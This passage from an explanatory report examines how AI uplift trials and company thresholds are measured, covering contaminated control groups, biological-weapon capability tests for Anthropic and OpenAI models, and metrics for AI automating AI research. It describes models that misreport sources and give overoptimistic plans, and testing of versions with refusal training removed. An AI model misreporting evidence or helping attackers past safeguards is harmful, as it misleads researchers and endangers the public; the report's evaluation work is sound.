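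METR is therefore changing the design and has listed several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop programmers from holding tasks back, but would give up the first trial's main innovation, letting programmers choose their own work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the holding back of tasks, but it would put off even more programmers and make effects harder to detect.

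METR also plans to use records of everyday work, tests of AI agents working alone, and questionnaires. When it published a survey of AI use in May 2026, METR described surveys as cheap but flawed because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. One such question is how long a task would have taken without AI, which becomes harder to answer the longer someone has worked with AI.

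### How contamination shrinks the measured effect

The effect of a contaminated control group is easy to calculate if those who get AI benefit as much as the AI group does. Let p₀ be the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with it, and c the share of the control group that gets AI-level help. The control group's success rate is then:

(1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁

Subtracting this from p₁ gives the measured difference:

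(1 − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose 40% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, a true difference of 30 percentage points. If half the control group gets AI-level help, its success rate rises to 25% and the measured difference falls to 15 points. The ratio of success rates falls from 4 to 1.6. A company that had promised to add stronger safeguards if the uplift reached 20 points would wrongly conclude that it didn't need them.

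The formula also works, on average, if everyone in the control group gets a little help. If AI search summaries give each person a quarter of the full benefit, c is 0.25. A larger trial doesn't remove this bias. Detecting an effect half as large also takes about four times as many participants.

Some people in the AI group may not use the AI, which shrinks the difference again. If a share a of the AI group and a share c of the control group use AI, the measured difference is (a − c) times the true one. In the office experiment, 81% of less-educated participants with access used the assistant, and an estimated 11% of those without access used some AI, a gap of 70 percentage points. Dividing the measured gain of 1.242 SD by 0.70 gives about 1.77 SD as the effect of using AI rather than having access to it. This estimate applies only to people who used AI because the researchers offered it,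 and it depends on the assumption that outside chatbots helped as much as the assistant did. Cruces and colleagues report the 1.242 SD figure because they were interested in access, and they call it conservative.

This correction requires an accurate estimate of c. In the first example, if half the control group had used AI but the researcher thought only 20% had, they would correct the 15 points to about 19 instead of 30. Removing known rule-breakers can also make AI seem more useful than it is. If the most determined participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves a control group that is less determined than the AI group. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty after the trial, letting participants admit to using AI without penalty. This would improve the estimate of c, but the rule-breakers still wouldn't be a random sample of the control group.

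### When the control group has lost skill

A trial can also overstate how much AI has improved performance, because its control group may do worse than people did before AI. Suppose 10% of novices could once complete the task unaided, but after years of relying on AI only 6% can. If 40% succeed with AI, the measured uplift is 34 percentage points, although the gain over the original unaided rate is 30.

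Even brief use of AI may lower unaided performance. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, these participants solved 57%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by using the assistant. A second experiment used an unaided pretest instead and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%.

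Most of the loss in the second experiment was among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and correct answers earned no extra pay. Some participants may have been less willing to try once the assistant was gone, rather than less skilled. Paying participants for correct answers might reduce this drop in effort.

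*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the worry about novices. Programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned it without AI. In other trials, using AI improved people's later work without it, so researchers can't assume that every control group has lost skill.

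Lost skill and contamination push the result in opposite directions and can cancel out. If unaided success has fallen from 10% to 6.7% and a tenth of the control group gets AI-level help, the measured difference is 0.9 × 33.3, or 30 points. That is the correct figure for the change since before AI, but only by luck. When half the control group gets AI-level help, lost skill can't fully offset the contamination. The measured difference would be only 20 points even if nobody could do the task unaided any more.

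Lost skill makes a trial's result wrong only for some purposes. The 34-point result is correct if a company wants to know what today's novices would lose if AI were withdrawn, but wrong if it wants to compare today's novices using AI with the novices of 2021.

### Three control groups and what each can show

Researchers can give the control group no AI, the AI available in a fixed past year, or the AI anyone can use today. The table continues the example in which 40% of people succeed with a new model. The last column shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

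| Control group | Question it answers | Control group's success | Uplift in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much does the model help people who would otherwise have no AI? | 10% | 30 | 30 |
| AI of 2023 | How much has progress since 2023 added? | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Today's public AI | What does this model add to what people already have? | 36% | 4 | 2,300 |

A control group that uses today's public AI is the easiest to recruit, because its members can work as they normally do and have little reason to cheat. But the difference between the two groups may be so small that only a very large trial could detect it. A company that compares its model with today's AI in a trial of 20 people will almost always find no significant uplift, whatever the model can do.

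Companies should choose the control group that matches the wording of their threshold. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for novices calls for a group without chatbots. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons calls for a group with the best models of 2023, and Microsoft's calls for a group with the tools available now. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group has AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging increases in risk against "appropriate base cases", which leaves the same choice open.

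A trial can include two control groups, one without AI and one with today's public AI. Comparing each with the group that uses the new model would show both the total change from having no AI and how much the new model adds to public AI. METR says that most costs of a laboratory trial are fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. Recruiting a third group would still cost more, but much less than running a second trial.

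### Ways to replace a missing control group

Researchers who want a control group to use AI from 2023 can give it archived models. Open-weight models are the easiest to keep. For other models, researchers depend on the developer. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Even with an identical model, if people have become better at prompting since 2023, the control group will do better than people did then, and the trial will understate progress.

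Reusing results from an older control group avoids some of these problems and costs almost nothing. METR thinks the 2025 laboratory trial helped establish how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. A later trial could give everyone AI and compare their results with that trial's internet group, in which five of 76 people completed all three core tasks. But with so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If 20% of a later group succeeded with AI, that uncertainty alone would mean the uplift could be anywhere from 5 to 17 percentage points. Participants would also not be randomly assigned to the two groups, so better equipment or more capable recruits could look like an effect of AI. A small new control group doing the same tasks would give some warning if conditions had changed.

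Having participants work offline or behind a firewall preserves random assignment and is probably the best option for trials that last a few hours. Over eight weeks, it becomes expensive and less realistic. In the laboratory trial, participants couldn't email anyone, post questions on forums or study at home, all of which a real attacker could do. If AI is most useful to people with nobody to ask, these restrictions could make its benefit look larger than it is. They also don't correct for skills people have lost by relying on AI, or for people who refuse to take part.

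Risk modellers can estimate what people could do without AI instead of measuring it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk from attackers who make "negligible or no use of AI", then ask experts how much AI changes each part of it. For cyberattacks, the parts are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss without AI is $10 million a year. If experts can only say that between 1% and 4% of attempts would succeed, the expected loss without AI is between $5 million and $20 million. If the expected loss with AI is $25 million, AI adds between $5 million and $20 million.

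*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack. Its estimates for attacks without AI were based on threat intelligence and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model. Nine experts then estimated the effect of AI on just one of these kinds of attack. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

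Unlike a trial, these models can account for more people attempting attacks because of AI. But they rely on judgement instead of an observed control group, and experts can misjudge even a simple baseline, as forecasters did for the laboratory trial's internet group. Some attackers in recent cybercrime cases may also have already used AI, in which case estimates based on those cases would overstate the risk without AI and understate the uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check such models against. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the risk could have been.

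## From helping novices to replacing experts: the biological and chemical thresholds

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions without waiting for conclusive evidence that their models could help novices make weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, even though it was unsure whether the model had reached the relevant threshold, according to gentic.news. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July. Since then Anthropic has treated successive models as able to help novices make known weapons, and the harder question has become whether a model can replace a specialist.

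### The precautionary decisions of 2025

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as having reached the company's High threshold. It did so without "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, as it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document it published with the model.

Seven specialists spent three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could delay a partly experienced attacker by months, and an undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgement.

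OpenAI based its decision on accumulated progress. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together bring a model over it. ChatGPT agent added little to its predecessor, so this reasoning works only when models are compared with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses.

### When every leading model gets the same label

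Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. In 2026 it treated Opus 5, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. (Each Mythos model also has a public version called Fable, which is the same model with stronger safeguards.)

Test results now have little influence on the CB-1 label. Anthropic wrote in its June *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that it would apply the label unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. On one long virology exercise, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.82 scored by the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewarded, and kept the label.

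The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images on which experts average 22.1%, has the same problem. On the original version of the test software, Mythos 5 scored 56% and Opus 5 scored 59%. After Anthropic updated the software, the order reversed, with Mythos 5 at 59% and Opus 5 at 55%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. All three models scored so far above the expert average that the test can't be used to tell which of them needs more protection.

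Models with the same labels can have different safeguards. Anthropic judged Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to be past CB-1 and short of CB-2, but it applied wider biology restrictions to the two Fable models than to Opus 5. It later applied the wider restrictions to Opus 5.5 too, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model.

### How Anthropic tests for CB-2

A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. No single score decides this. Anthropic combines ratings by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, exercises in which people plan a project with it, and computer tasks that it can mark automatically. These were the main results for the two models:

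| Evaluation | Comparison | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work | 57 people skilled in biology and machine learning | Above the 90th percentile | Above the 90th percentile; one run in eight beat everyone |
| Designing RNA sequences | The same 57 people | Above the 75th percentile; one run beat everyone | Above the 75th percentile |
| Planning how to protect a crop from an engineered disease | Plant disease specialists who also used the model | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | Specialist teams slightly ahead |
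| Ratings by biology experts | A scale that ends at "world-leading expert" | Two rated it level with or above a knowledgeable specialist | Median of 2 out of 4 |

A model above the 90th percentile did better than all but five or six of the 57 people. The comparison of best runs is less impressive than it sounds, because each model had eight attempts. A user who didn't know the answers would also need a way to recognise the best attempt.

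### Mythos 5: close to the line

The crop exercise produced the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner who was expert in using language models. Independent experts graded their plans and estimated that producing them without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist scored higher than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

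Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were luck, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five. But a generalist only has to match a specialist to replace one, and the exercise gives some reason to think that the generalists did.

Two other trials tested misuse more directly. In one, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave the first group significant uplift, but with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually weak chemist there could account for much of it. In the other, five teams planned a biological attack scenario. Each had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, yet every plan had critical gaps. No team worked without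 the model, so the trial can't show how much the model improved the plans.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model was weak at producing original ideas and at strategic judgement. For example, the model sometimes identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it anyway. Anthropic also expected the model to perform worse in real research than in tests, and had not been able to test the model's designs in a laboratory. Still, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

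That last admission matters because Anthropic had recently changed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" attackers and is now whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In August Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been much harder for Anthropic to say that Mythos 5 fell short. However, the new threshold also covers less destructive weapons than the old one did, so the change was not simply a relaxation.

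In practice, Anthropic acted as if the threshold might have been crossed. When it launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. The model's CB-2 verdict therefore affected the public less than one might expect.

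### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic was more definite that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, even though the model scored slightly higher on several tests. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. Biology experts who had tried both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. No expert has given any Claude model the top rating.

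The experts' main complaint was poor judgement. The model gave optimistic plans and revised them only when someone objected, and some of its figures were guesses. It almost never invented citations any more, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them into later work. This is good evidence that the model doesn't meet the CB-2 threshold, because it can't replace a specialist if a team still needs one to find its mistakes.

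Most of the experts, however, worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 from which Anthropic had removed the training to refuse harmful requests. The company suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the finished model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. An attacker who got past the finished model's safeguards might therefore have a better assistant than the experts did.

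Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again found that it did not reach CB-2. The exercises had changed and now included one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. A team of phage experts wrote the best report, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

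Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have changed it. He doubts that this method will catch the decisive improvement in advance. His question is fair, because a feasibility score of 3 would be more reassuring if Anthropic had said beforehand that a score of 6, or a clear win for generalists, would count as crossing the threshold.

### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but had reservations about how Anthropic reached that conclusion. It relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemistry. Without the chemist who gave a rating of 0, the average chemistry rating would have been about 3 instead of about 2.

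The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The reviewers estimated that the people's time was worth two to ten times as much as the model's allowance. Anthropic's own results offer some support for their suspicion. When Mythos 5.1 had twice as many tokens, 24 hours and eight earlier attempts to learn from, it improved on every measure. But a higher RNA score might not have changed the verdict, since the model was already above the 90th percentile and Anthropic put more weight on its poor judgement.

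The reviewers' most serious objection was that nobody outside Anthropic had assessed the overall conclusion. Outside organisations ran or marked several of the biology tests, but none judged whether all the results together supported that conclusion. METR had done a preliminary assessment of the same model's ability to do AI research, and the reviewers wanted something similar for biology, with access to the unpublished results. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

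Uncertainty about a threshold also tends to favour the company. gentic.news argues that when a capability is hard to measure, a rule requiring evidence that the threshold has been crossed is biased towards finding that it hasn't, and suggests intermediate warning levels. Anthropic's wider biology restrictions already work somewhat like such a level, but the company applies them at its own discretion.

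### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's closest equivalent to CB-2 is its Critical threshold, which a model can reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. Experts from Signature Science, a national security company, designed scenarios to test whether ChatGPT agent could do this, and rated none of the results Critical. OpenAI reports that the model could draw together published work but was not significantly more helpful than existing resources for designing threats that were new, feasible and dangerous.

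OpenAI sets no baseline for Critical, so the "existing resources" of July 2025 could include other chatbots. That would make the test harder to meet than a comparison with the tools of 2021. The result is also too old to be much evidence about OpenAI's models of late 2026.

### What "expert level" means

Whether a model is "at expert level" depends on which expert score it is compared with. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, the models that OpenAI examined in 2025 beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. On another test, about correcting laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%. A model that scored 48% would be above expert level if compared with the median and below it if compared with the consensus.

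Whether a model outperforms people also depends on the choice of questions. OpenAI uses 350 virology questions from the non-profit SecureBio, on which the human average is 40%. SecureBio also helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, where the expert average is 22.1%. A model that scored 30% on both would beat the average only on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The experts averaged 22.1% working without AI, against a time limit and under strict marking, so the score doesn't show that they were poor virologists. The test's developers gave each expert questions from their own specialism, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain the low average. The Mythos system cards include no details of how the experts were chosen or paid, though both could affect the result. An expert on a flat fee might well give up on a difficult question that one working for a bonus would keep trying to answer.

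The 57 people in the RNA test were probably applying for jobs, which would have given them a stronger incentive. Anthropic calls them "candidates" and says they came from the leading edge of the US labour market. But the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has been collecting their results since 2018. Someone who took the test in 2025 could have had a chatbot, which no one had in 2018, and better machine-learning methods. The cards contain no information on whether participants could use AI. If the later ones did, the group mixes aided and unaided skill, and its 90th percentile doesn't represent skill in any particular year.

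The reference person for CB-2 is one of the few best specialists in the world. A model that beats the average virologist, or most job applicants, could still be far worse than that specialist. The first crop exercise came closer to this standard, because two of its specialists were world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it. Anthropic's evidence on Mythos 5 also included a task about a harmless virus used in gene therapy, but there the model had to beat an existing computer program, with no human comparison.

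### If the expert has AI too

Whether a model counts as expert-level can depend on whether the experts it is compared with use AI. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, 2.6 times the average for unaided experts. But an expert who simply submitted Mythos 5's answers would score 59%, and by that standard Mythos 5.1 would no longer be at expert level. A real expert using Mythos 5 might score lower by overruling correct answers, or higher by catching mistakes.

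The unaided expert is usually the better comparison for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a specialist alone can produce a plan worth 50 marks, a generalist with AI can produce one worth 65, and a specialist with AI can produce one worth 70. If 50 marks are enough to make a weapon, the generalist with AI is already dangerous, even though AI has also improved the specialist's score. Comparing the generalist with the aided specialist instead shows how much an attacker would still gain by recruiting a specialist. Anthropic's wording suggests a comparison with the unaided expert, because its example of a world without the model has only the AI of 2023.

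In the crop exercises, however, the specialists also had the new model, which made the test stricter than the threshold. If generalists with AI do as well as specialists with AI, they presumably do at least as well as specialists without it, so the Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence of substitution than it first appears. For the same reason, the specialists' slight lead with Mythos 5.1 is weak evidence that the model could not replace an unaided specialist. In the example above, the specialists lead by five marks even though the generalist has passed the level an unaided specialist could reach.

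Adding specialists who work without the model would test this directly, but they would need more than 16 hours. Seven of the nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise thought the task impossible without AI. The unaided group might need the 40 to 95 working days that the graders estimated for Mythos 5. That is too long to fit before a release, but a company could run such a study every year or so.

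## Thresholds that compare AI with AI researchers

With enough time and money, an evaluator can still find out what a plant disease specialist achieves without AI, but this is much harder for an AI company's own researchers, who use the newest models all day, often before anyone else can. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for AI that can do their researchers' work or greatly speed it up, because they worry that new dangers, including biological and cyber ones, could then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them.

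Suppose a research team produces 100 units of work a month without AI and 400 with it, while the model alone would produce 150. The model can already replace the researchers if the threshold is the unaided team's output, but it falls far short of what the team actually produces with AI. A better model would raise the team's output as well as its own, so a threshold based on the AI-assisted team might never get easier to meet.

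### OpenAI's 2024 baseline

OpenAI deals with this problem by fixing the date of its baseline. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. OpenAI then requires tighter security. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research, in which case OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

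Either of two signs would show that a model had reached the Critical threshold. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The other is an improvement as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

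Researchers already had chatbots in 2024, so the 2024 baseline includes some AI assistance. The test of a superhuman agent doesn't specify which year's scientists the agent must outperform. An agent could outperform a scientist of 2024 long before it outperforms a scientist of 2026 who has a team of agents. The test of pace does specify a year, but it gives a late warning, as OpenAI acknowledges by calling it a lagging indicator. If the company waits three months to be sure that a fivefold pace is sustained, it will by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 rate.

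### Anthropic's 1,000-fold year

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two such thresholds. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. That job changes as AI improves. New researchers usually start with tasks that someone else has specified, which AI is good at. If they now direct agents instead, a model that could do everything a new researcher did in early 2025 might still be unable to do a new researcher's job in 2026.

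The higher threshold concerned the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any extra chips. Anthropic estimated average yearly growth from 2018 to early 2024 by multiplying three figures:

- 4.2 for the computing power used to train leading models
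- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training

The product is about 35. A model would reach the threshold if it caused two years' worth of progress in one. Because growth compounds, that means 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. (Simply doubling 35 would give 70-fold growth, which is far less than two years' progress.)

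Squaring also magnifies any error in the last of the three figures, which was an informal estimate. If the correct figure was 2, yearly growth was about 24-fold and the threshold should have been about 550-fold. If it was 4, the threshold should have been about 2,200-fold.

### The revisions of 2026

By July 2026, Anthropic's threshold compared its models with its entire research staff instead of an entry-level researcher. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the threshold is met if the models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what the staff cost. This is much harder to satisfy than the old test, because a company could automate every junior job and still need senior people to decide what to work on.

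AI fully replacing researchers would also be a late sign of danger. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. METR agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic's policy now covers this possibility with an alternative condition based on a doubling in the pace of progress. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Research automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A company that doubled its pace just by buying more chips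 would not meet the condition.

Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, with computing power and efficiency each tripling. Twice that pace would mean 81-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's fivefold pace, if it lasted a whole year, would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth. A company whose progress was accelerating would therefore meet Anthropic's test of pace long before OpenAI's.

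### Steady progress that would have slowed without AI

AI might double the pace of progress compared with what it would be without AI, yet leave it no faster than before. Suppose effective compute still grows ninefold a year, but would grow only threefold without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. AI has then doubled the pace, since threefold annual growth would take two years to produce a ninefold increase. Under version 3.4, however, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

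This is sensible for preparation time, because people who test models and build safeguards have to keep up with the actual pace, and a steady pace gives them as much time as before. Anthropic can also estimate the actual pace from its models' results, while the threefold figure would be a guess about a world without AI.

But the offset may not last. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown and new data centres ended the shortage, growth without AI would return to ninefold. If AI still doubled the pace, actual growth would jump to 81-fold. Anthropic would then suddenly need safeguards that it describes as "moonshot" projects, such as unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers.

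The rule also does not account for theft. A rival whose own progress had slowed to threefold a year could double its pace by stealing the model. The model would be just as useful to the rival whether or not Anthropic's progress had sped up. AI's contribution to progress is therefore probably a better guide for security decisions than the overall pace. Anthropic's policy suggests that adding earlier thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible, and one of these could cover this case.

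### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic later tried to measure the rest. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how much AI research is done by AI.

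IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

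A figure like 26% depends on which tasks are on the list. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says these fixes would not otherwise have been made. If a list includes many such jobs, AI's share rises even if people do as much as before. The ratings also come from the same family of models that did the work, and people would need to check a sample to find out whether this affects the ratings.

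OpenAI has published its AI agents' success rates on tasks grouped by how long each would take a person, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

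OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured success. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If agents succeed in 40 sessions out of 100, fail in 40 and leave 20 uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rate can stay flat as agents improve if researchers give them harder work.

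The same account shows how hard it is to apply OpenAI's High threshold. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that is not necessarily equivalent to three assistants for each researcher. An agent's eight hours may be worth much more or much less than an engineer's, and a mid-career engineer would presumably finish most tasks that take a few hours. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An average can therefore suggest that every researcher has an assistant when many have much less.

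Anthropic's figures are higher but not comparable. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. Anthropic also tested research judgement by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking models what to do next. The judge rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, better than the researcher's decision 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

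### Why more output need not mean faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's trials with programmers show how hard it is to compare work with AI to work without it.

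Even if the fourfold figure were right, progress would probably speed up by less, because other parts of the research take as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If writing code takes half the time needed to improve a model, and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.78 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the process would be twice as fast, the minimum that would satisfy Anthropic's condition. Most of the remaining gains would have to come from speeding up the other half, which includes waiting for experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff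 have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Computing power is another limit. OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so AI may not be the only cause. Extra experiments may also be less useful than the first ones. A team that could test its best 100 ideas and can now test 200 will usually learn less from the second hundred. That is one reason why, as Anthropic notes in its policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

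Anthropic's estimates fit this pattern. In April it estimated that AI had sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, although its staff put the increase in their output at fourfold. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of output, a fourfold increase in output would double it, so the two estimates imply slightly weaker returns. Both are too rough to support a forecast, but they show why a productivity survey can't settle whether the company has crossed its threshold.

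### Whether the pace has doubled

The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason is that its models now beat the highest human scores on many of its automated research tests, so those tests no longer measure how close a model is to replacing the company's staff.

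In CoBench, a newer internal test, a model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and reported in September that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that score. Stating a number makes the verdict easier to check. But if the engineers used AI to find the original solutions, the test compares the model with researchers who had AI help. The test also covers diagnosis rather than the choice of what to research.

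Anthropic also combines many benchmark results into a capability index and looks for a change in its slope. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations in the system card for Mythos Preview, the slope had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, so whether it had at least doubled depends on when the change is assumed to have begun. After seeing later models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had since continued at about the old rate.

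The earlier rate of progress may already include help from AI. Anthropic's trend line covers the models before Mythos Preview, but Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had been available since February 2025. If AI had already sped up work on some of those models, the line is steeper than it would have been without AI, and comparing new models with it understates the acceleration. The same problem arises when a trial's control group uses AI, but Anthropic can't recruit a new group to replace its baseline.

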